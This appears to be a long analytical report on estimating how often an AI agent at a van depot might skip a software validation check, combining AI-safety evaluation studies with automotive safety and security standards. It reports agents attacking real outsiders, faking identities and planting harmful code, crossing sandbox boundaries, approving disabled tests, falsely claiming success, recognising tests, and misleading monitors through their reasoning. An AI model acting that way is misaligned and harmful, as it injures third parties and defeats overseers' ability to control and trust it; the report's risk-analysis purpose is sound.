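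A model that suspects a test may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing real is at stake, so the measured rate of harmful choices could be too low or too high. Researchers look for signs of this suspicion in what models write. In *Instrumental Choices*, a review of 1,680 runs found only 11 clear mentions of a possible test, and the agent took the shortcut in one of those 11. This count is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

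The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that behaviour changed little when models said they were being tested. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and could undo the difference by adjusting its internal activity. Because the researchers created this difference on purpose, the second result shows that the problem is possible, but not that it is common. At least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

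Role-play is a related problem, because a model trained on a lot of fiction may continue a dramatic story in the way the story seems to require. An agent that receives a dozen increasingly desperate messages, the last from a board member of a company near collapse, has reason to treat the situation as a story. Comparisons between its behavior there and on an ordinary night at the depot are therefore doubtful. This objection is stronger against PropensityBench than against *Instrumental Choices*, where the agent has to discover the dilemma in the files, but *Instrumental Choices* still can't rule out role-play.

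The way researchers look for harmful behaviour can also produce misleading results. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unapproved behaviour in their first environments and had to modify them until some appeared. They think this is common in the field, and they call the error it can cause circular analysis. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a scenario that threatens the agent, and the true rate of harmful behaviour is 2% in every one. If the team runs each version 50 times, there is an 80% chance that at least one will show a rate of 6% or more. If the team then removes the threat from that version and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 2%. The team may conclude that the threat caused the behaviour, when the higher rate was due to chance.

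To guard against this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their modifications on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, rather than on the combination most likely to produce bad behaviour. This protects the comparisons between features but does not make the absolute rates typical of ordinary use, because the team still selected environments in which models misbehaved.

The label "unapproved" can mislead too. In one environment, a user asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase, and failing to send it counts as unapproved behaviour. Recent Claude models often failed to send it when their goals conflicted with the user's, but many had stopped to ask for clarification. At the depot, asking would be right.

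### Results on newer models

Newer models tend to do better on these tests. In *AM-Bench*, the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 12.5% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to better safety training. Sehwag and colleagues had suggested that later models may instead learn to avoid the patterns of particular tests without becoming safer elsewhere, and two pairs of models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

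*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests of whether they would resist unsafe pressure from a teammate and report misconduct. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted the pressure in 75% of tests.

The leading models' remaining failures occurred mostly because they judged that breaking a rule would do no harm. In one kind of task, the model is responsible for a project's software tests, one of which is faulty and rejects correct code. A teammate who wants to release on time switches off the faulty test and asks the model to approve the change. Claude Opus 5.5 approved it three times, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. It always refused when switching off a check could hurt someone, as in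 a task where the check protected people with a sesame allergy.

The depot's validation check also protects people, but the agent sees no sign that anything is wrong with the file. An agent that follows rules when it can see the danger may still skip this check.

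## What the 2026 testing incidents show about rates

The experiments described so far put agents in situations that researchers had designed to tempt them. In July 2026, agents took harmful shortcuts against real people during a test meant to measure their skill. The testers recorded the number of runs, and Anthropic later did the same for similar incidents of its own. The rate of such behaviour ranges from about one in five to about one in 69 million, depending on the denominator.

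### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute ran seven models on two security exercises in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations on the open internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

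| Model | Runs | Runs with action against outsiders | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula for proportions, which assumes that the runs are independent. These runs were not, because misconduct in one run made misconduct in later runs easier. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. If the 43 Mythos 5 runs carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval widens to between 9% and 43%. The 20 is a guess, but the true interval is certainly wider than the one in the table.

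The institute also counted 19 separate actions in the 10 runs. Most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so dividing 19 by 122 would exaggerate how often trouble started.

In some runs, faulty instructions barred agents from the network they needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of its 10 runs with these instructions. This count is separate from the 9 in 43 because the forbidden network was part of the simulation. The agent broke a rule in those runs, but it was also doing what the testers had intended.

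### Replays of the incident

On long tasks, agents continue from summaries of their earlier work. In the institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) summarised the agent's run, stopping just before it submitted the harmful code. They edited the summary and let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated replies from the outside world, so nothing reached the real internet.

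The edits added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked as often as before, including in every run with all 16 edits. Attacks fell, to 3 runs in 25, only when the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack. Five other models also attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm real people. For three of the five, this mismatch between answers and actions was slight or absent when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

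Anthropic ran similar replays of a different Mythos 5 incident for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that possibility but had no clear effect on its actions. A single line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet stopped the planned attack in every replay, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

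The two results may differ because the institute put its facts in a summary of past work, while Anthropic put its decisive line in the latest output. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in the record, but only 40% of the time if three turns of its own work followed the reminder.

These replays start after the agent has chosen its path, so they measure how often it continues on that path, not how often it chooses it. To study the earlier stages, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated exercises, each opening with a summary of failed attempts, and ran them on eight models. Anthropic built its own replica, an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and ran it 150 times. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting harmful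 code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

| Model | UK AISI: tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Anthropic: at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not reported |
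| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not reported |

The studies' rates are similar for Mythos 5 but differ a hundredfold for Mythos 5.1, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver harmful code in 8% of the institute's runs but created a false identity in 27%, which is much closer to Anthropic's 39%. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that tries to draw out bad behaviour. The company warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

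### Why newer Claude models did better

Both organisations found lower rates in the Claude models released after Mythos 5, but they explain the drop differently. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the later models raised it far more often. The later models may have behaved well because they recognised the test, so the institute is not confident that better alignment explains the improvement.

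Anthropic puts more weight on training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and earned a reward only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one, which it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training more practice on such impossible tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released model scored 4.1.

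That is better evidence than a comparison of models released months apart, because the two versions share a starting point. But it still concerns reasoning in simulated scenarios, graded by another model, and the extra training could also have made the copy better at spotting tests. The explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from either study how much each contributes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as the institute's study, and according to XenoSpectrum the two organisations still disagreed.

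By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's Astra acted out of scope more often than its two predecessors. Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote in its reasoning that the replies from its tools were fabricated. GPT-5.5's rate of zero doesn't clearly show restraint, because when that model held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. The depot would have to retest its agent after every change of model rather than assume that the newer one is safer.

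### Seven runs in 481 million

Anthropic's own incidents were accidents of access. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four incidents, comprising seven runs, they got into real outside systems:

- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that test new packages.
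- Opus 4.7, in four runs of one exercise, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, searched for it and broke into a neighbouring system.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to abandon the task, couldn't, and eventually entered an outsider's machine.

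A first search of about 141,000 transcripts (the records of individual runs) found three of the incidents. Anthropic found the fourth in August and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The wider search first checked for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

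Seven in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million. In the replica, Mythos 5 acted harmfully about 80 times in 100, a rate some 56 million times higher. The low rate is the product of how often the triggering situation arises and how often an agent then acts harmfully. The replica measures only the second factor, so the two rates are consistent.

Nobody has counted the triggering situations in the 481 million transcripts, but it is possible to work backwards from the seven runs.

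| Assumed rate of harmful action in the situation | Situations needed to produce seven harmful runs | How often the situation arose |
|---|---|---|
| 82% (Mythos 5 in the replica) | About 9 | 1 in 56 million transcripts |
| 12% (Sonnet 5, the lowest in the replica) | About 58 | 1 in 8 million |
| 0.1% (an arbitrary low value) | 7,000 | 1 in 69,000 |

Even if the replica exaggerated the tendency more than 800-fold, as in the last row, the rarity of the situation accounts for a far larger factor, about 69,000. The institute's runs, which took place on the real internet, suggest that the exaggeration is much smaller. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of them, about a quarter of its rate in the replica.

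This argument depends on defining the situation narrowly, as an exercise with an open connection and no permitted solution within reach. The first search covered 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet during a security exercise. The three incidents found there comprised six runs, or about one in 23,500. If an open connection alone defined the situation, the agents' restraint would explain more of the gap than the situation's rarity would. But even with a connection, an agent has little reason to attack outsiders if it can finish the exercise without them, so the narrow definition seems better.

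The rate of 1.5 in 100 million is therefore of little use to the depot. It reflects how rarely Anthropic's exercises went wrong in a particular way. If approvals at the depot stall one night in twenty, its own triggering situation arises about 18 times a year.

### What the scan could have missed

If the seven events were independent, chance alone would give the rate a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 3 in 100 million. But the four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company in the same exercise, so the real uncertainty is larger.

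Missed incidents could matter more. The search found all four known incidents again, but that is a small test. A search that catches only three-quarters of such incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time. The reviewer was also a model, and an agent's reasoning can mislead a reviewer. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning described the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

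The search also had a severity threshold. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, including a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website and others that worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four incidents, but they are closer to a skipped validation check, and some came from ordinary internal use.

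The search might have missed an agent that skipped a check inside a company's own systems, because the first stage looked for traces such as public web addresses. The depot's agent, for example, would leave no such trace by installing a file on a van. The transcripts do not represent everyday work either, because the kinds that Anthropic lists come largely from testing and training. Their lengths also vary greatly. The incident runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, so a rate per hour of work could differ considerably from a rate per transcript.

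The incidents changed one official likelihood rating. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after the disclosures and did not state the size of the increase.

### What caused the behaviour

No component failed the way a memory cell fails. The misconfigured connections and instructions were human errors, but they only made the harmful route available or blocked the permitted one. Nobody asked the agents to harm outsiders. UK AISI concludes that the agent acted to complete its task and that nobody had instructed it to deceive people.

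The task involved attacking a simulated network, which makes these agents different from one that installs updates. For that reason, Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But agents also tried to cross boundaries in its tests of ordinary programming and data work. In tasks that an agent could not finish without crossing the boundary of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

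In every incident the agent had met an obstacle, whether a hard exercise, a missing target or instructions that ruled out the solution. The best evidence that the obstacle mattered comes from a replay of the internal research model's incident. Anthropic restarted the model from the point at which the target disappeared and offered it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, and the model gave up within four turns every time. Obstacles do not fully explain the behavior, because Mythos 5 also acted against outsiders in some of the institute's runs where it had the instructions it needed.

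It is harder to establish whether the agents believed their targets were real. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had kept referring to their targets as simulated. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the task continue. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but the agent had clearly said it was dealing with real systems after only 1% of its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues reached a similar view. Their replays also weaken the more innocent explanation that the agent's own summary had misled it by calling real people "personas", because Mythos 5 still attacked after they removed such wording from every version.

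Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. It touched the company's system in 69% of replays, in 23% when the system carried a notice that access was not permitted, and in none when the operator directly prohibited it. Information that stops one model may therefore have little effect on another.

Both organisations accept that their set-ups contributed. The institute had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. Nobody was watching the runs live, and general security monitoring raised the alarm only on the fourth day. The institute had judged this arrangement acceptable for earlier models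 and admits that it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Anthropic's instructions did not define which systems were in scope, and its pre-release tests had never combined conflicting signs about whether the environment was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution.

UK AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Mythos 5 is no less prone to attack outsiders than it was in July, but it should now have far fewer chances to do so, so the rate of 9 in 43 would be a poor forecast for UK AISI's next test.

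## Rating the agent's choice as a fault

Under ISO 26262, the van's unwanted torque is ASIL D whether a memory fault, an intruder or the agent put the bad numbers into the steering controller, because the hazard analysis takes the torque as given. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) says the standard counts any unintended behaviour relative to the design intent as a malfunction, whatever the source of the underlying failure. Torque from a bad file therefore counts as a malfunction.

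This rating is useful to the steering engineers, who might meet it by making the controller reject any torque limit above a safe maximum. That would stop the supplier's file even if the agent skipped the check. But the rating gives the depot no information about the agent. The hazard would still be ASIL D if the depot replaced an agent that skips the check on one stalled night in five with one that never skips it.

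### The stalled approval as an exposed situation

One way to rate the agent's choice is to give the stalled approval an exposure class, as one would for driving on a motorway. ISO 26262 defines an operational situation as a scenario that can occur during a vehicle's life, which is broad enough to include a night at the depot. If approvals again stall about 18 times a year, exposure is E3 by frequency. It is also E3 by duration if each stall lasts six hours, since stalls then take up 1.25% of the time.

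This class can't replace the E4 for motorway driving. S3, E3 and C3 would give ASIL C, but the torque is just as dangerous on the motorway whether or not an approval stalled the night before. The stall affects only how the bad file gets into the van. Analysts would have to rate a separate event, the installation of an unvalidated file, and keep the result apart from the ASIL.

Used that way, exposure measures a real influence on agents' behavior, since an agent has little reason to skip an approval check if approvals never stall. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports on 16 models that worked on tasks with and without particular hazards. On average, the agents exceeded their authority in 43.1% of runs with a hazard involving authority, and in none of the matching runs without hazards.

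However, analysts who rate exposure assume that the malfunction occurs, so if they rate the stalled approval E3, they in effect assume that the agent skips the check every time. GPT-5.5, which took no shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, would get the same class as Gemini 3 Flash, which took many.

In the fraud triangle, a model of human financial misconduct, the three conditions for fraud are pressure, opportunity and a rationalisation that lets the person accept the act. Zhang and colleagues adapted these to AI agents as perceived threat, perceived opportunity and reasoning. At the depot, the deadline creates the pressure, and the stalled approval and the installation rights create the opportunity. An exposure class can cover both, but it leaves out the reasoning that leads the agent to skip a check when approval stalls.

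### The choice as a systematic failure

The shortcut fits ISO 26262's idea of a systematic failure fairly well. The depot could remove it by changing the design so that installation rights depend on the check, but not by replacing a part. Khlaaf treats the failures of AI systems as systematic and argues against analysing them with methods built for random hardware failures, because those methods don't uncover the underlying design problems.

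But a systematic failure recurs whenever its conditions do, and an agent that goes through the same stalled night twice may skip the check once and wait once. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the part of a model's error that stays the same from the part that varies between runs:

Error = bias² + variance

Suppose an agent should never skip the check, but skips it in a share p of reruns of one night. In a simple version of the equation, bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p), so the total error is p and variance makes up a share 1 − p of it. Variance is therefore 80% of the error if the agent skips the check in a fifth of the reruns, and none of it if the agent skips the check in all of them.

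The depot would have to calculate this separately for each night, because an overall skip rate of 20% could come from either kind of failure. If the agent skips the check in one rerun in five on every night, the failure looks random. If it skips it in every rerun on one night in five and never on the others, the failure is systematic, and the depot can look for what is different about those nights.

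Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their data come mostly from wrong answers and faulty code by models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about rule-breaking by current agents. The July incident looks less like such an accident, because a single agent kept up one effort against outsiders through many actions.

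### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), attributes harm that occurs without a malfunction to functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or performance too poor for the situation. It causes harm only under a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour.

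In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, Conrad and Schildbach (2024) describe a cruise control whose radar has a narrow field of view, so it works well on a straight road but detects a slower car too late on a bend. The night at the depot follows the same pattern.

| Step | Cruise control | Depot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | The radar's field of view is too narrow for bends | The agent installs without the check if it can't otherwise finish |
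| Triggering condition | A slower car is ahead on a bend | The approval is unanswered and the vans leave at six |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car brakes too late | The agent installs an unvalidated file |
| Harm | The car hits the one in front | The file is defective and a van leaves its lane |

A goal conflict can therefore serve as a triggering condition, as long as analysts describe it with observable facts, such as an unanswered request, an open job and a departure time. "The agent cares more about finishing than about the rule" would not work as a triggering condition, because nobody could check when it was true.

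Conrad and Schildbach apply the standard to software that plans a car's path. The planner's goals can also conflict, because it tries to make progress along the road while obeying constraints. In an emergency it may relax the constraints for traffic rules and comfort, but never those that prevent collisions. Engineers can read these priorities in the planner's equations, whereas a language model's priorities come from training and can shift with small changes in wording. For example, giving a forbidden tool a harmless name nearly quadrupled o4-mini's use of it.

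The insufficiency is harder to classify than the trigger. A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability, but the agent was capable of leaving the job open. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents recognised that they were violating a constraint and went ahead, which a radar cannot do. If nobody told the depot's agent what to do when an approval doesn't arrive, the specification was insufficient and the depot can correct it. If the instructions said to leave the job open and the agent installed the file anyway, neither kind of insufficiency describes the case well.

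Engineers who follow ISO 21448 also try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios they don't know about. This is difficult with agents because conditions interact. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, 18.9% of the failures in runs with several hazards didn't occur in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Some may have been absent from those runs by chance, since an agent that fails occasionally won't fail in every run. Even so, the depot should test late approvals, tight deadlines and faulty tools together as well as separately.

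System-theoretic process analysis, developed by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, leads to a similar description without ISO 21448's terms. Analysts list the actions a controller can take and ask in which contexts each would create a hazard. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied the method to three AI systems, including an automated insulin injector, in *From Silos to Systems*. At the depot, the unsafe action is installing a file before the check has run, and analysts looking for causes would find that the supervisor's reply was missing. The analysis leads directly to a requirement for a gate, but it doesn't produce a likelihood.

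Read literally, ISO 21448 doesn't cover the depot's agent. The standard is meant for functions that rely on complex sensors to interpret their surroundings, and ordinary power steering isn't one. It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. The depot would be borrowing the standard's method, which seems reasonable as long as the depot doesn't claim compliance.

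### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplements both standards for vehicles that contain AI. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of the AI in the vehicle, including that AI's interactions with AI outside the vehicle. It does not cover the development of outside AI, but developers of such AI can use the standard as a reference where their own field has no guidance.

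The document also includes value alignment, which it defines as behaviour aligned "with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) found only a few short sections on value alignment. The suggested methods are adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. The depot could test the agent and write clearer instructions, but reward modelling is part of training, which the model's developer controls.

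Feakins and colleagues also tried four language models in an open-source system that lets drivers control a car by voice. When a driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it could not assist. This shows that such a failure can happen, but the model is old and each model received only 30 commands, so the test doesn't show how often it happens. Unlike in the depot example, the model did too little rather than too much, but again no part had broken.

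Rating likelihood under ISO/PAS 8800 requires error rates for the AI component. The standard assumes engineers have already derived these from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out, but nobody has done that for the depot's agent.

### The agent as a software tool

Part 8 of ISO 26262 has a procedure for deciding how far engineers can trust a software tool, such as a compiler. According to itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, engineers first ask whether an error in the tool could introduce a safety-relevant error into the product or prevent an existing one from being found. The tool impact is TI2 if either is possible and TI1 if not. Engineers then rate their confidence that they will prevent or detect the tool's errors as high (TD1), medium (TD2) or anything lower (TD3). *ISO 26262 tool confidence levels* gives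 the resulting tool confidence level (TCL).

| Tool impact | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no further qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, as Siemens explains, engineers have to use additional qualification methods.

The agent keeps an existing error from being found when it skips the check, so its impact is TI2. The check doesn't count as detection because the agent can bypass it, and the agent's own report is also poor evidence. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, agents falsely claimed success in 27.4% of runs without hazards and 59.3% with the authority hazard. Detection is therefore rated TD3, which combines with TI2 to give TCL3, the level with the least confidence.

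If the depot adds a gate outside the agent that reliably blocks unvalidated files, detection becomes TD1 and the agent becomes TCL1. Unlike the ASIL and the exposure class, this rating changes with the safeguard the depot is considering buying, so it is the most useful of these ratings for that decision. But it doesn't measure how often the tool errs, so without the gate, an agent that skips one check in five gets the same TCL3 rating as one that skips one in a million.

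*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains that engineers treat the tool as a black box and can qualify it with a set of tests. This suits a depot that can't inspect the model. But according to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), the tool's user is responsible for the qualification, which holds only for a specific application. The depot therefore couldn't rely on a general certificate from the model's developer.

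The procedure is also meant for tools used in development, but the agent installs finished files on vans in service. The consultancy LHP already applies the procedure to generative AI in safety-related development. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI.

### A failure rate for the agent

There is a good case for using a failure rate, which, unlike these ratings, would express how often the agent will skip the check. The depot can use test runs on a simulated van to calculate a probability of failure per demand, as engineers do for an airbag. It doesn't have to decide whether the agent was determined to finish, misread the rule or lost track of it, so people who disagree about whether a language model can have motives can still agree on how many checks it skipped.

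Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, estimated such probabilities for agents that read the official hazard statements for chemicals. Their results also show how repeated runs can mislead. They submitted nine substances to each of three models, ten times per substance. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in its 90 calls. When the researchers treated each call as a separate demand, their estimates of its failure probability ranged from 0.05% to 3.6%, depending on their prior assumptions. When they counted each substance once, the range was 0.4% to 33.5%.

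If the depot reruns one stalled night a thousand times, it will learn a lot about that night but much less about the next one, because repeated runs of the same night are not independent pieces of evidence.

### Copies of one model fail together

Independence also matters if the depot uses a second agent to review the first one's work. Engineers describe shared failures with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that affect the whole redundant group at once. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) calls it the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508. Suppose the installing agent and the reviewer each wrongly accept a skipped check on 5% of stalled nights. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.25% of those nights. If half of each agent's failures have a shared cause, both fail on about 2.6%, about ten times as often.

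For copies of one model, a beta factor of a half may be too low. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When the agents were copies of one small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. With the same overlap, the depot's two agents would both fail on 4.7% of stalled nights, and the reviewer would catch only about one failure in twenty. Part of the overlap may come from the handoff, since the second agent works on what the first passes on. But using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, which suggests that copies also share tendencies. Choosing a model from another vendor brought no clear further benefit.

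Different models make many of the same mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models overlapped more. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, convert the correlation ρ between agents' errors into an effective number of independent agents:

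Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten copies of one model, ρ was 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent agents. Across different models, ρ was 0.40, so ten agents would be worth about 2.2. Both studies measured wrong answers rather than broken rules, and Begin and colleagues used mostly small open models, so the depot can't apply these figures to skipped checks. They still suggest that a different model is a better reviewer than a copy, though a gate that uses no language model would be better than either.

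The vans can also be affected together, since one bad file can reach all forty in a night. If the agent installs a defective file on one stalled night in a hundred, the average is 0.4 affected vans per stalled night, but that average comes from 99 nights with none and one night with forty. If many depots use the same model and receive the same file, their bad nights may coincide.

### Updates and safeguards

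A failure rate is a useful forecast only while it stays roughly constant. A chip's rate does for much of its working life, but the agent's can change as soon as the developer updates the model or the depot rewrites the instructions. With 18 stalled approvals a year, the depot would need more than 16 years without a skipped check to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1% per stalled night. It would have changed models many times by then, and newer models have not always behaved better. Simulated nights would supply the evidence much sooner, as long as they vary as real ones do and the agent doesn't behave differently because it recognises a test.

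Safeguards also don't change how often a chip fails, so a monitor that catches 90% of its dangerous failures cuts their rate to a tenth. An agent, however, may try again after a safeguard stops it. If a gate stops 90% of attempts to install an unvalidated file and the agent gives up after one, 10% of its shortcuts succeed. If it makes up to three attempts with the same chance each time, 27% do. It may also find a route that the gate doesn't cover, such as a maintenance override.

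Agents don't always persist, as Anthropic found when it gave its internal research model a penalty-free way to end an impossible task. But the depot can't rely on multiplying the agent's old rate by the gate's 10%. It would have to rerun the stalled nights with the gate in place and count the unvalidated files that reach a van by any route.

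## Rating the agent's choice as an attack

A security analyst would treat the events at the depot that night as a route to a harmful result and estimate how much effort it takes. The agent skips the validation check and installs the file with rights it already has. ISO/SAE 21434 does not count a program as an attacker, but an analyst can still apply the standard's scales. The scores below were calculated for this report from the example values in Annex G and assumptions about the depot.

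### One shortcut under three approaches

Skipping the check takes the agent minutes (0 points for time). The agent has to be proficient with the installation software (3) and know how the depot's update process works, which is restricted information (3). Its access is unlimited (0), and it needs only the depot's ordinary software (0). The attack potential totals 6, so the feasibility is high.

Under CVSS, the agent acts through a local account, the complexity is low, the installation rights count as high privileges, and no user has to help. The score is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.80, which is very low. The attack-vector approach uses only the local access and gives a low rating.

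The table compares these results with those for the intruder who breaks into the update server. The risk values assume severe impact.

| Approach | Agent's shortcut | Risk value | Intruder's attack | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | 6 points, high | 5 | 21 points, low | 3 |
| CVSS | 0.80, very low | 2 | 2.22, medium | 4 |
| Attack vector | Local, low | 3 | Network, high | 5 |

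The attack potential approach ranks the agent above the intruder, and the other two approaches reverse the order. If the depot uses CVSS and acts only on risk values of 3 or more, it will ignore the agent.

The approaches differ mainly in how they treat the access that the agent already has. Attack potential measures the effort still needed, so existing access makes the attack easier. CVSS lowers the score when an attack requires high privileges, because an outsider would have trouble getting them, but the agent had them from its first night at work. If the analyst stops treating the privileges as an obstacle, the CVSS score rises to 2.52 and the rating to medium. This score is also the maximum that Breier and Hou calculate for any local path, so CVSS can never rate a local path high.

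A CVSS score can even fall after a change that achieves nothing. Suppose the depot restricts the installation command to administrators, then gives the agent an administrator account so it can keep working. The score falls from 1.83 (low) to 0.80 (very low), although the agent can still do everything it could before.

The choice of "local" is debatable too. If an analyst decided that the agent reaches the vans over a network, the result would be a low CVSS score of 1.23 and a high rating from the attack vector method. The attack potential result is more stable. Even if the shortcut took an expert a month, the total would be 13 and the feasibility would still be high. This method is meant to rate how easily the agent could do this, and its result is also the most sensible of the three.

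### The same score for very different agents

Suppose one agent takes the shortcut in one of every 1,000 stalled approvals and another takes it in half of them. With 18 stalled approvals a year, the first skips the check about once in 56 years and the second nine times a year. Both need the same time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment, so both score 6 points. Their CVSS and attack-vector ratings are also the same.

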